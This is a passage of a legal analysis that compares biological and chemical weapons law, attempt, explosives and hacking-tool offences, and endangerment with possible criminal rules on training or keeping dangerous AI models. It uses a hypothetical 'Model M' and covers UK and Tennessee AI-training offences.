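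The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids its parties ever to "develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile" nuclear weapons. Its ban on making them is as strict as any in international law, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined, and the ban applies only to governments that had already decided to do without them.

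Most other weapons are subject to a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. During the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, a state must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A government that wants a new missile, for example, has to consider whether its forces could aim it accurately enough to spare civilians, and may build it if they could.

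The duty to review weapons includes the study stage, so it begins as early as any ban on development and earlier than the biological ban. It is also much weaker, because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Few states have described how they do it. The review concerns lawful use in war, so it need not consider whether someone might steal the weapon or whether the world would be safer without it.

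### What individuals may not make

Treaties bind states, so a scientist who grows anthrax in a garage goes to prison only if national law makes that a crime. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to pass whatever laws it needs to prevent such work on its territory. Congress did so with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and added the smallpox offence in 2004. The chemical weapons offence, section 229, is in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons* (2011).

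| US offence | Conduct | Does purpose matter? | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a) | Knowingly developing, producing or keeping a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon | Yes: the purpose must be something other than protection, genuine research or another peaceful aim | Up to life |
| Section 175(b) | Knowingly possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system of an unjustified type or quantity | Yes: a peaceful purpose must reasonably justify what the person holds | Up to 10 years |
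| Section 175c | Knowingly producing, engineering, synthesising or possessing smallpox virus | Hardly: the only exception is for work by or under the authority of the Health Secretary | 25 years to life |
| Section 229 | Knowingly developing, producing, possessing or using a chemical weapon | Yes: purpose and quantity determine whether a chemical is a weapon | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies |

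A researcher who grows a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine commits no offence under section 175(a). But if she makes smallpox virus for the same purpose without the government's authority, she faces at least 25 years in prison, and her good intentions are no defence. Congress explained the difference in findings printed with the statute in the U.S. Code. It found "no legitimate reason" for a private person or company to make or hold the virus without explicit government authorisation, and reasoned that unauthorised production markedly increases the chance that terrorists will obtain it.

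That severity requires an exact definition, and Congress had trouble writing one. The statute covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any "derivative" of the main smallpox virus that shares more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. Although smallpox is one of the best-studied viruses in the world, the percentage of shared genes was a poor measure of danger. Health officials feared that the definition might include cowpox and vaccinia, related viruses that scientists use to develop vaccines. In 2006, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repealing the section because it could make useful research criminal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) settled the immediate worry by interpreting "derivative" to mean a virus that people had made from the smallpox virus.

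A definition by purpose can also be too broad. Carol Anne Bond, of Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a burned thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, the ban on chemical weapons. Its wording covered her conduct, since the chemicals were toxic and she meant to hurt someone. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that Congress had not clearly intended the ban to reach a local assault.

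Congress also gave the government a way to stop dangerous work without proving a crime. Under section 177, it can ask a civil court to halt the development of a biological agent whose type or quantity has no apparent peaceful justification. The developer can defeat the request by showing that the purpose is peaceful and the quantity reasonable.

### Why the judges at Nuremberg acquitted Hjalmar Schacht

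International criminal law has been slower to punish the making of weapons. Schacht, the president of Germany's central bank, devised a system of short-term notes that helped to pay for Hitler's rearmament. After the war the Allies tried him before the International Military Tribunal for conspiring to wage aggressive war and for planning and preparing it. The judges called him a central figure in the rearmament programme, but their judgment, in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, states that "rearmament of itself is not criminal". The prosecution had to show that he rearmed Germany as part of the Nazi plans for aggressive war.

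Schacht testified that he had wanted a strong Germany that other countries would treat as an equal, and that he tried to slow the programme when he discovered its real aim. In support of this, he had urged Hitler to spend less on arms, and Hitler dismissed him from the bank in January 1939. The evidence against him was that he understood German finance well enough to see that the spending made sense only as preparation for war. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*, the case depended on inferring that he "did in fact know of the Nazi aggressive plans". The judges were not sure of this beyond reasonable doubt and acquitted him.

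Walther Funk, who succeeded Schacht as economics minister and head of the central bank, did similar work, but he started after the plans were clear and helped prepare the attack on the Soviet Union. The judges convicted him of crimes against peace. The two verdicts differed mostly because of what the prosecution could prove each man knew. The Soviet judge dissented from Schacht's acquittal, arguing that Schacht had knowingly prepared the economy for aggressive wars (text reproduced by PHDN, a French history site).

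The ruling concerned ordinary arms, which every state may have for its defence. It does not imply that a national court must find a plan for war before convicting someone of making a banned weapon, and section 175c requires no proof of one. However, the acquittal still reflects international law fairly well. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to use poison gas or biological weapons, but contains no separate crime of developing them.

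### Two biological programmes that nobody used in war

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s, soon after signing it, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug and vaccine organisation that hid a vast weapons programme. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons, which the Soviet Union never used in war. Before becoming its deputy head and moving to the United States in 1992, Ken Alibek ran a plant in Kazakhstan that could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax if war came.

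This clearly broke the treaty, because no vaccine programme needs hundreds of tonnes of anthrax. The programme also killed Soviet citizens, even though its weapons were never used. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, which belonged to the army's side of the same effort, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause only in 1992.

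Other governments had suspected the truth but could not prove it. The convention had no inspectors, and a state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The first senior defector from Biopreparat did not reach Britain until 1989. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, still writes that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992. Dando and Whitby (2024) conclude that an effective biological convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

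The American dispute was about the purpose of three secret projects that *The New York Times* reported in September 2001. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine, as Russian scientists had reported doing. The first two projects used harmless substitutes for real germs, and the government said all three were defensive.

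The argument for such work is that a country cannot prepare for a weapon it does not understand. A vaccine may fail against an altered strain, for example, and testing a sample is the surest way to find out. The argument against it is that other governments see only a secret programme making bombs and germs. Each may then start a defensive programme, with results as useful for attack as for defence. *Ethical Problems*, an essay on preventing chemical and biological warfare, notes that much weapons research also resembles legitimate civilian work. Scientists must study how certain insecticides poison people, for example, to protect those who make and spray them. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, had already examined whether anyone can tell offensive research from defensive research.

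The treaty treats the projects differently. Its first paragraph allows germs that have a protective justification, so a small sample of the altered anthrax for testing the vaccine would probably be lawful. Its second paragraph forbids weapons and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and makes no exception for protection. The government's best reply on the bomb was that it had designed its copy for measurement, not attack. Critics could answer that a faithful copy has the same design as the original, whatever its builder hopes to learn. The critics' argument is stronger, because the government's would let any state build a bomb and call it a test model. American criminal law is more lenient than the treaty here, since section 175 extends the protective and research exception to delivery systems.

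All three projects would have been easier to defend if the United States had disclosed them. Parties to the convention exchange information about their defence programmes each year, but the American declarations left these projects out. Two months before the newspaper report, the United States had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections.

### What carries over to AI

Weapons law can cover things that have peaceful uses, although people sometimes argue that it is a poor model for AI because weapons have none. Smallpox virus has almost no peaceful uses, but chlorine does have them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chlorine by looking at the purpose it is meant for. Applied to AI, a purpose test works well against someone who trains a model to help design a pathogen for an attack, but it does not reach a developer who wanted a good general model and found afterwards that it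 could also help a murderer.

A ban modelled on the smallpox statute would cover that developer, but Congress could write that statute because smallpox is one virus, with a known gene sequence and almost no legitimate private use. Nobody can identify a dangerous model from its weights the way smallpox can be identified from its genes. Training compute is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it may be as poor a guide to danger as the 85 percent rule, since it could include harmless models and miss a small one fine-tuned for biology. A ban with a licensing exception might still suit a narrow class, such as models trained specifically to design more dangerous pathogens, where Congress could plausibly repeat its finding about smallpox.

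Section 175(b) lies between these approaches. A person violates it by knowingly holding something that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, whether or not they planned an attack. An equivalent for AI would require a developer to explain why it needs a model with a particular dangerous skill. But the developer could not meet such a rule by holding less, as a waterworks can when an inspector finds that its 60 tonnes of chlorine are too much and orders it to give up 58. One copy of a model's weights is all a thief would need, and the developer often cannot remove the dangerous skill without losing the useful one. A court would have to ask instead whether a weaker model would serve the same purpose. That question would be hardest for researchers who deliberately train a dangerous model to study it, as it was for the builders of the copied Soviet bomb.

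Weapons inspection methods carry over to AI only in part. Training a very large model takes a data centre full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect more easily than a hidden vat of anthrax, and proposals for treaties limiting AI training rely on this. But finding a data centre does not reveal what skills a model is acquiring there, just as visitors to Biopreparat's buildings could not tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant by its fermenters. Checking storage is harder still, because an inspector who watches a company delete one copy of a model's weights cannot be sure that there is no other.

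In 1921 the British politician Robert Cecil proposed that scientists make all their research on war gases public. He thought that using gas would become impracticable if every nation knew the same things. Whatever its merits for gas, the idea transfers badly to AI, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give the capability to everyone, including people whom no threat of retaliation could deter.

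### Model M under weapons law

The company that trained Model M has broken none of these rules. The treaties bind governments, and a language model is neither a germ nor a poison. It is also not a delivery system under section 175, because that term means something that physically spreads an agent. If the company's testers had followed the model's instructions and made smallpox virus without authority, their serious crime would have been making the virus. Article 36 would apply only if a government wanted the model as a weapon or a means of warfare. Schacht's judges would have even less reason to convict the company than they had to convict him, since nobody has planned an attack that its work could serve.

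If Congress extended the statutes from germs to AI models, the company would still not violate the extended section 175(a), because it did not train Model M for use as a weapon. Section 175(b) would require it to justify keeping the model. Research on safeguards is a protective purpose, but the company would have to show that it needed these particular weights and could not use a less capable model.

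A version of section 175c would be far harsher. Once the tests showed what Model M could do, the company would knowingly possess a forbidden model, and storing it carefully would be no defence without a licence. Training the model would be harder to prosecute, because the offence requires knowledge and the company only suspected at that stage what the model would be able to do.

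## When criminal law punishes preparation, possession and the making of tools

The statutes on biological and chemical weapons do not cover a pipe bomb made at home with gunpowder, but ordinary criminal law may still punish its maker before anything explodes. An inchoate offence is a crime that is complete before the harm it aims at occurs, and attempt is the best-known example. Legislatures have added offences of possessing dangerous things, making tools for crime, and exposing other people to danger. These offences differ most in the mental state they require. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, but a British court can convict an employer of exposing the public to a risk that the employer never noticed.

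### Attempt

A driver who takes a bend too fast and nearly kills a cyclist has not attempted murder, however reckless she was, because she did not intend to kill. When someone does intend a crime, the law must still distinguish preparing for it from beginning to commit it. American and English law draw that line in different places.

Many American states have based their criminal law on the *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, adopted in 1962. Its attempt section, reproduced in OpenCasebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate" in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. According to the textbook chapter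 *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the drafters wanted to widen liability for attempt because they thought anyone who had deliberately gone this far was dangerous enough for the state to step in.

In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 makes a person guilty of an attempt only if they do something "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. Judges have sometimes read this very strictly. In 1990 they quashed the conviction of a man named Campbell for attempted robbery. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note when police arrested him within a yard of a post office door, but he had not gone in.

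The facts of *People v. Lehnert* (Colorado, 2007) would probably lead to opposite results under the two tests. Lehnert had told a friend about a plan to kill two people with pipe bombs, and police found bomb-making materials in Lehnert's home. A jury convicted Lehnert of attempted murder. An appeals court reversed the conviction, but the Colorado Supreme Court restored it because collecting the materials for a planned killing can be a substantial step. An English court would very likely have called it preparation, because Lehnert had not taken a bomb to either victim and so was further from a murder than Campbell was from a robbery.

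The American code allows a defence to people who completely and voluntarily give up their plan, but not to those who stop because they have seen the police. English law has no such defence once an attempt is complete. The American defence partly answers Alexander and Ferzan's objection that a person who has only bought poison may yet change her mind. She can be guilty under the American test while she can still change her mind, but the defence gives her a reason to do so.

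### Explosives, and the burden of explaining them

An English prosecutor could have charged someone like Lehnert without relying on the law of attempt. The Explosive Substances Act 1883 makes it a crime to make or possess explosives with intent to endanger life, and it treats the materials for making explosives as explosives. Parliament passed the act very quickly because it feared bombings by Irish nationalists.

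Section 4 of the *Explosive Substances Act 1883* applies even when nobody can prove what the maker intended. The prosecution must show that a person made an explosive, or knowingly had one, in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that it was not for a "lawful object". The accused is then guilty unless he shows that his purpose was more likely than not lawful. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

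The UK Supreme Court's *R v Copeland* (2020) explains why Parliament shifted the burden. It relies on a 1971 judgment by Lord MacDermott, the chief justice of Northern Ireland, who wrote that the evil lay in the bomb-maker's guilty purpose, which is inherently difficult to prove. He called the section a compromise because it neither bans possession outright nor makes the prosecution prove an unlawful plan. The maker is also usually the person best able to explain what was made. The rule is hardest on an innocent maker whose explanation is true but difficult to support.

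Chez Copeland, a 22-year-old in Coventry, had become fascinated by bomb disposal after watching the film *The Hurt Locker*. He used a garden shed to make about ten grams of HMTD, a high explosive so sensitive that friction can set it off. He had already let off small quantities of other explosives in the back garden, and he said he wanted to understand how they worked. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held that curiosity could not be a lawful object. The UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that experiment and self-education could be one. Lord Sales said that a chemistry teacher or a commercial research laboratory might need the same defence, and that the accused did not have to say exactly how he would use the substance. According to The Independent, a judge then cleared Copeland of terrorism charges, and he admitted owning a stun gun and acquiring an explosive without a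 certificate.

The majority also kept two limits on the defence. It approved the result in the earlier case of a man named Riding, who had built a pipe bomb to see whether he could. He could have found out by filling the pipe with sand, so his curiosity did not explain why he used gunpowder. Lord Sales added that an experiment stops being a wholly lawful object if the maker knows it will injure other people or damage their property, or is reckless about that risk.

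The second limit soon decided an appeal, *Flint & Anor, R v* (2020). Anthony Holmes had made gunpowder and two unstable high explosives at his home in Burnham, and one neighbour logged nine bangs in ten days. The trial judge wrongly told the jury that Holmes's lack of a licence ruled out any lawful object. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction anyway, because visible carelessness toward neighbours defeats the defence, and his explosions had been a public nuisance and had broken two windows and a paving stone.

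### Tools with lawful and unlawful uses

A burden like that would be intolerable if it applied to ordinary tools. Ormerod and Laird (2021) observe in *Computer misuse offences* that the things people could use for computer crime range from a screwdriver to complex software. Legislators have therefore tried to distinguish criminal tools by their design or by their maker's state of mind.

| Law | What it covers | Link to wrongdoing | Must the maker intend a crime? |
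|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2512 (US, 1968) | Making, possessing or selling eavesdropping devices | The design makes the device "primarily useful" for secret interception | No: it is enough to know, or have reason to know, what the design is useful for |
| 17 U.S.C. 1201 (US, 1998) | Making or supplying tools that defeat copy protection | The tool is "primarily designed" for that, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for it | No, but criminal penalties require a wilful breach for gain |
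| Budapest Convention, Article 6 (2001) | Making, supplying or possessing devices and programs for computer crime | The tool is designed or adapted "primarily" for such crime | Yes |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A (UK, added 2006) | Making, supplying or obtaining any article | None in the design | Yes for making; suppliers need only believe that criminal use is likely |
| Criminal Code, section 202c (Germany, 2007) | Making, obtaining or supplying programs | The program's purpose is computer crime | Yes, or at least accept that a crime will follow |

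Under the American eavesdropping law, liability depends mainly on the object. When Congress passed the law, a Senate committee gave examples of devices it would cover, such as a microphone disguised as a fountain pen. An ordinary small microphone is not covered merely because somebody could hide it. Someone who makes the pens cannot defend himself by saying he hoped for innocent customers, because he had reason to know what the disguise was for. The main exceptions are for telephone companies, government agencies, and those who supply them under contract.

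Under the copy-protection law, the maker's aim matters more, but Congress did not make it the only test. A company that says it designed its program for making back-up copies can still break the law if the program has little commercial use other than getting around copy protection, or if the company advertises it for copying films. The statute has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but researchers have often found their conditions narrow.

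The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, covers a tool only if it was designed primarily for crime and the accused intended it to be used for crime. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says that the drafters wanted to stop dangerous acts "at the source", before a black market in hacking tools could grow. They considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most tools with lawful uses. The treaty does not cover tools made for authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

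The convention also lets a state opt out of much of this. According to the text in the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime legislation* (2016), a government need not criminalise making hacking tools at all, but it must still punish people who sell or distribute stolen passwords with criminal intent. The drafters evidently considered some kinds of supply a more urgent problem than making tools.

British law also treats the supplier more severely than the maker. Under section 3A of the 1990 act (*Computer misuse offences*), a programmer who writes a password-guessing program is guilty only if she intends someone to use it for a crime. If she gives it to someone she believes is likely to hack into a bank with it, she is guilty even if she hopes he won't. The maximum sentence is two years. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance tells prosecutors that possession alone is not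 an offence. To judge whether misuse was likely, they should consider factors such as whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. According to Ormerod and Laird, the prosecution must prove that a supplier of many copies believed a particular copy was likely to be misused, not just that she expected criminals to use some of them.

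Germany's law caused more alarm because it referred to a program's purpose without the word "primarily". While drafting it, the government had said that the law could cover a program even if crime was not its only purpose. After the law took effect, the manager of a security firm and a computer science professor in Berlin were among those who complained to the constitutional court. The firm broke into clients' networks at their request, sometimes with malicious software from anonymous hacker forums. The professor gave students programs such as nmap, which scans computers for openings, and he knew that a few students had misused them.

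In *2 BvR 2233/07* (May 2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take up the complaints because the law did not cover what the complainants did. It held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing the listed crimes, and only if that intention shows objectively. It is not enough that the program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. The court had said much the same about software for falsifying a car's mileage in *2 BvR 1589/05* (2006). The law therefore did not cover the professor's tools with lawful uses. It did cover some of the firm's malicious software, but the firm was not criminally liable because it did not intend to help a crime.

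Suppose a programmer writes a tool to test her employer's network and includes a feature that erases all traces of the break-in. If a statute used the "primarily useful" test for such tools, that feature would count against her, because it helps a thief more than an employee with permission. Under "primarily designed", her reason for including it would matter, and she might have a good one. Under a test of intention alone, she would not be liable. Suppose another programmer writes a plain network scanner to help a friend rob a bank. He would be guilty under British law, though not under tests based on the tool's design.

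Every test that uses the word "primarily" also works poorly for AI, because it compares lawful uses with unlawful ones regardless of how bad the unlawful ones could be. If 99.9% of what people would do with a general model is harmless and the rest could help someone start an epidemic, the model is not primarily useful for killing. Yet the eavesdropping law covers a microphone hidden in a pen, which is far less dangerous.

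### Endangering other people

Endangerment offences take account of how serious the harm could be. Under section 211.2 of the American Law Institute's code, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", even if nobody is hurt. The accused must have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the code presumes this of anyone who knowingly points a gun at another person, loaded or not. There is no separate defence, but the accused can argue that the risk was small, that there was a good reason for it, or that he was unaware of it. The man with forty litres of petrol in his cellar might be guilty if he knew how easily it could catch fire and kept it there to save a trip to the petrol station.

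Under section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose members of the public to risks to their health or safety. The prosecution has to prove the exposure but not recklessness. The employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

In 1993 the Court of Appeal ruled on a case against the trustees of London's Science Museum, which had not properly maintained its cooling system. Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the system's water, but nobody was known to have fallen ill. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that bacteria had got into the air where passers-by could breathe them in. The judges held instead that a risk means a possibility of danger, so it was enough that the bacteria could have escaped. Requiring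 more would have made the act much weaker at preventing disease, because inspectors would have had to wait until the bacteria were outside. The House of Lords added in 2008 that the act does not cover trivial or fanciful risks.

Of all these offences, the one in the museum case comes closest to the objection to keeping a dangerous model, because the danger was inside a building and the offence was failing to contain it well enough. But bacteria can drift out of a cooling tower in water vapour without anyone's help, whereas a model would have to be stolen.

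### How far should such offences go?

Douglas Husak argues in *Overcriminalization* (2008) that if an offence is aimed at a risk and can be committed without hurting anyone, it should meet several conditions. The risk has to be substantial, the offence has to reduce it in practice, the state has to be entitled to forbid people to cause the harm directly, and the offender has to be to some degree culpable for the harm that might follow.

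Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, in *Preventive Justice* (2014), accept that a government has a duty to protect people from serious harm, but insist that it treat people as capable of choosing not to offend. They are wary of offences that cover early preparation without strong proof of criminal intent. A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), focus on harm that happens only if another person freely chooses to cause it. They think it is unfair to hold a tool's maker responsible for that choice unless the maker joined in it, for example by encouraging it or deliberately helping.

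The law of attempt satisfies all these writers best, because the prosecution has to prove that the accused meant to commit the crime himself. Ashworth and Zedner's concern about early preparation is still a reason to prefer the English test to the American one. But under the English test, the police might have to arrest a bomber like Lehnert for some other offence or wait until the bomb was on its way.

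The explosives offence is harder to justify. HMTD can blow up the house next door without anyone deciding anything further, so Simester and von Hirsch's objection has little force against the offence. But a court can convict a maker who took great care and had no plan to hurt anyone, because he could not prove his purpose. Such a conviction is hard to reconcile with Husak's condition about culpability or with the presumption of innocence, which Ashworth and Zedner value highly. The best defence of section 4 is that very few people need to make high explosives, and those who do can usually explain why.

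The British rule on making tools and the German law, as the court has narrowed it, meet Simester and von Hirsch's test because they require the maker to intend a crime or at least accept that one will follow. The American eavesdropping law requires less, though its supporters could answer that a man who hides a microphone in a fountain pen has already chosen to help eavesdroppers. The copy-protection law is the hardest of the tool offences to justify by Husak's standards, since breaking a digital lock may do little harm and the ban also covers tools that people could use for lawful copying.

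Reckless endangerment meets Husak's conditions well, provided that courts insist on a truly substantial risk. The museum offence does not, because it requires neither a substantial risk nor proof of fault. It is easier to accept because a convicted company pays a fine, and because a museum that lets bacteria grow in its cooling water has usually been careless. All three theories were developed mainly for individual defendants facing prison. An organisation that makes money from a hazard and can pay experts to control it has less reason to complain than an individual if it must prove that it took care.

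### Judging Model M

The company that trained Model M is not guilty of attempt, however many steps it took, because the American and English tests both require intent and the company does not want anyone to make a pathogen. A group that trained the same model to plan an attack might be guilty of attempt in Colorado, where training it could be a substantial step. In England the training would probably count only as preparation, but the group's members could be guilty of conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime.

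Model M is not an explosive, so section 4 of the 1883 act does not apply. If Parliament extended the section to dangerous models, the test results would probably raise a reasonable suspicion, and the company would have to show a lawful object. Research would count as a lawful object after Copeland's case. But prosecutors could cite Riding's case and argue that a less capable model would have been enough, just as a pipe full of sand would have been enough for Riding. The act also treats making and possessing separately, so the company might easily show that it trained Model M to build a useful general product but struggle to explain why it still had the weights three years later.

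The tool offences would not apply to the company even if the dangerous skill were hacking, because it did not design the model primarily for crime and does not intend any. That might change if it gave someone a copy. Under the British rule, a company that supplied the model to a customer would be guilty if it believed the customer was likely to use it for computer crime, even if it did not want the crime to happen. These laws therefore support the case for regulating release rather than training. Supporters of rules on training can reply that the laws were written for tools that do limited damage, and that Parliament set stricter rules for explosives.

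Endangerment is the most serious legal threat to the company. Using the earlier table's first row, the chance of an attack over three years was 0.059 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. By comparison, Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver carries a risk of 1 in 6. An American court might not call 1 in 1,700 substantial, though it could decide otherwise if an attack might kill 10,000 people and the company had no good reason to keep the model. Because the offence requires conscious disregard of the risk, a charge based on keeping the model after the tests would be stronger than one based on training it.

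If the company were in Britain, a prosecutor could compare its servers to the museum's cooling system. The court would first have to accept that the company exposes the public to a risk even though harm would require a theft and then a murder, a question the museum case did not decide. If it did, the company would have to prove that better security was not reasonably practicable, and British courts expect a company to pay for security unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose the company could have spent £5 million to cut its yearly chance of losing Model M from 2% to 0.2%. Over three years, that would reduce expected deaths from 5.9 to 0.6, at a cost of about £940,000 for each death avoided. British officials commonly value preventing a death at around £2 million, so the company would have no defence. It would be convicted for poor security, and the same charge would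 fail against a company that had trained an identical model and paid for the better security.

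## Laws and bills that make training an AI model a crime

Prosecutors could apply the laws on explosives and hacking tools to an AI model only by stretching them. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers in Britain, Tennessee and the US Congress drafted legislation that would make it a crime to build certain AI systems, even if the builder never releases them. Britain enacted its version, Tennessee replaced its version with a study, and the federal bill remains a proposal.

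### Britain's offence of making a generator of child abuse images

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the act of the same name, describes how offenders fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the fine-tuned models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for abuse images online, found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It was already a crime to make or possess the images, but not the models.

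Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years. "Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the section covers both a complete model and a small file of extra weights that changes what someone else's model produces. The maker is guilty even if the model has never produced an image or left the maker's computer. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it is also guilty.

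English courts are already familiar with the phrase "made or adapted for use" from the definition of an offensive weapon in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953. A knuckleduster is made for injuring people, and a man who breaks a bottle to fight with it has adapted it. A kitchen knife is neither made nor adapted for injury, so carrying one breaks the act only if the carrier intends to hurt someone with it. Section 72 has no equivalent rule about intention. A general image model is like the kitchen knife, so it should not become an illegal generator because someone could misuse it, or even because its owner plans to. The government has promised in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

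A court would apply the words of the act, however, and they are unclear about uses that a developer expects but does not intend. For example, a hobbyist might remove the filters from an image model and fine-tune it to draw any sexual scene a customer describes. He intends it for images of adults, but he knows that some customers will ask for children. The section does not require abuse images to be the main purpose, and it does not specify whether a use he merely expected counts as one he adapted the model for.

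It is also unclear what the prosecution must prove about a maker's state of mind. People accused of possessing or supplying a generator can defend themselves by proving that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Makers have no such defence, probably because nobody can make something *for* a use without having that use in mind, so the prosecution has to prove the purpose anyway. English courts also presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly said otherwise. A prosecutor could reply that section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, on running websites for abusers, expressly requires an intention to facilitate abuse, whereas section 72 does not. That argument is weak because it would make the word "for" almost redundant. It would also expose a developer to liability if its general model had learned to make such images from material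 that nobody noticed in its training data.

As of late August 2026, ministers had not brought section 72 or the matching sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland into force. The Scottish version is slightly narrower, covering generators of photographs and of images that look like photographs, but not of drawings.

### Permission to test

A tester has to ask a model for abuse images to find out whether it will produce them, and producing one is a crime. Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability* reported that the government would let designated AI companies and child-safety organisations examine models and check their safeguards. The act therefore includes a Technology Testing Defence. The UK government says this allows a minister to permit relevant organisations to possess abuse-image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as learning what the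 models can do.

Section 72 has its own defence for anyone who acts to prevent or investigate crime, and a safety tester might qualify. But the tester would have to prove the defence in court after being charged, and few companies would let their staff run that risk. Permission in advance is much safer, although the government describes it as covering possession of a generator. A researcher who wanted to fine-tune a harmless model, to see how easily an offender could do the same, would be adapting a model as well as possessing one, and would need to know that her permission covered both.

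### Fake intimate images and the defence of reasonable steps

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. It does not forbid possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The section has been in force since June 29, 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on it.

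The test here is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the maker built the tool to create fake intimate images, whatever the maker's own purpose was. Calling a product a photo editor therefore does not protect a company if the advertisements show women losing their clothes. But unlike under section 72, the maker is not guilty if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool on people who had not consented.

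The difference follows from whether each product has a lawful use. An adult may agree to appear in a fake nude picture, so a nudification tool has some lawful use, and a careful maker can try to confine it to that. A generator of child abuse images has no lawful use, however careful its maker is. The defence also favours makers who keep control of their tools. A company that runs its tool on its own servers can block photographs of strangers and ban users who break the rules. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove those controls, and a court might well find that keeping the weights private was a reasonable step.

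### Tennessee's felony of training a companion

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493*, filed in December 2025, would have made it a crime to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to do any of eight things. Three were encouraging suicide, encouraging criminal homicide, and encouraging people to cut themselves off from their families or hand over financial details. The other five had more to do with how the system behaves than with harm: giving emotional support, acting as a companion, answering as if it were a licensed health professional, behaving so much like a person that a user might feel able to befriend it, and simulating a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms.

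The offence was a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee, and carried 15 to 60 years in prison. The bill contained no defences. Anyone aggrieved by a violation could sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, and a court could order the developer to stop operating the system until it was retrained. The crime was complete once the training was done, whether or not anyone ever used the system.

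The bill appeared after several American families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. Training is arguably relevant to such disputes, because rewarding a model for keeping users talking can make it clingy, and a warning on the screen may not undo that. But the bill would have missed most of the conduct that frightened people, because it covered only developers who acted "knowingly", and hardly any developer knowingly trains a model to encourage suicide. If a chatbot does so, the likely cause is that training for agreeableness went wrong. Nearly every chatbot developer does knowingly train its model to hold a natural conversation and to answer kindly when a user is upset, and the bill would have made this ordinary product design a crime on a par with murder.

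The bill exempted customer-service bots, video-game characters and simple voice assistants only from its definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot". The exemptions would not have protected developers, because the offence applied to "artificial intelligence", a much wider term that included such chatbots. A bank that trained a telephone assistant to sound human would still have been covered by the offence, because it would have simulated a human voice. So would a medical school that trained a simulated patient for students to practise on.

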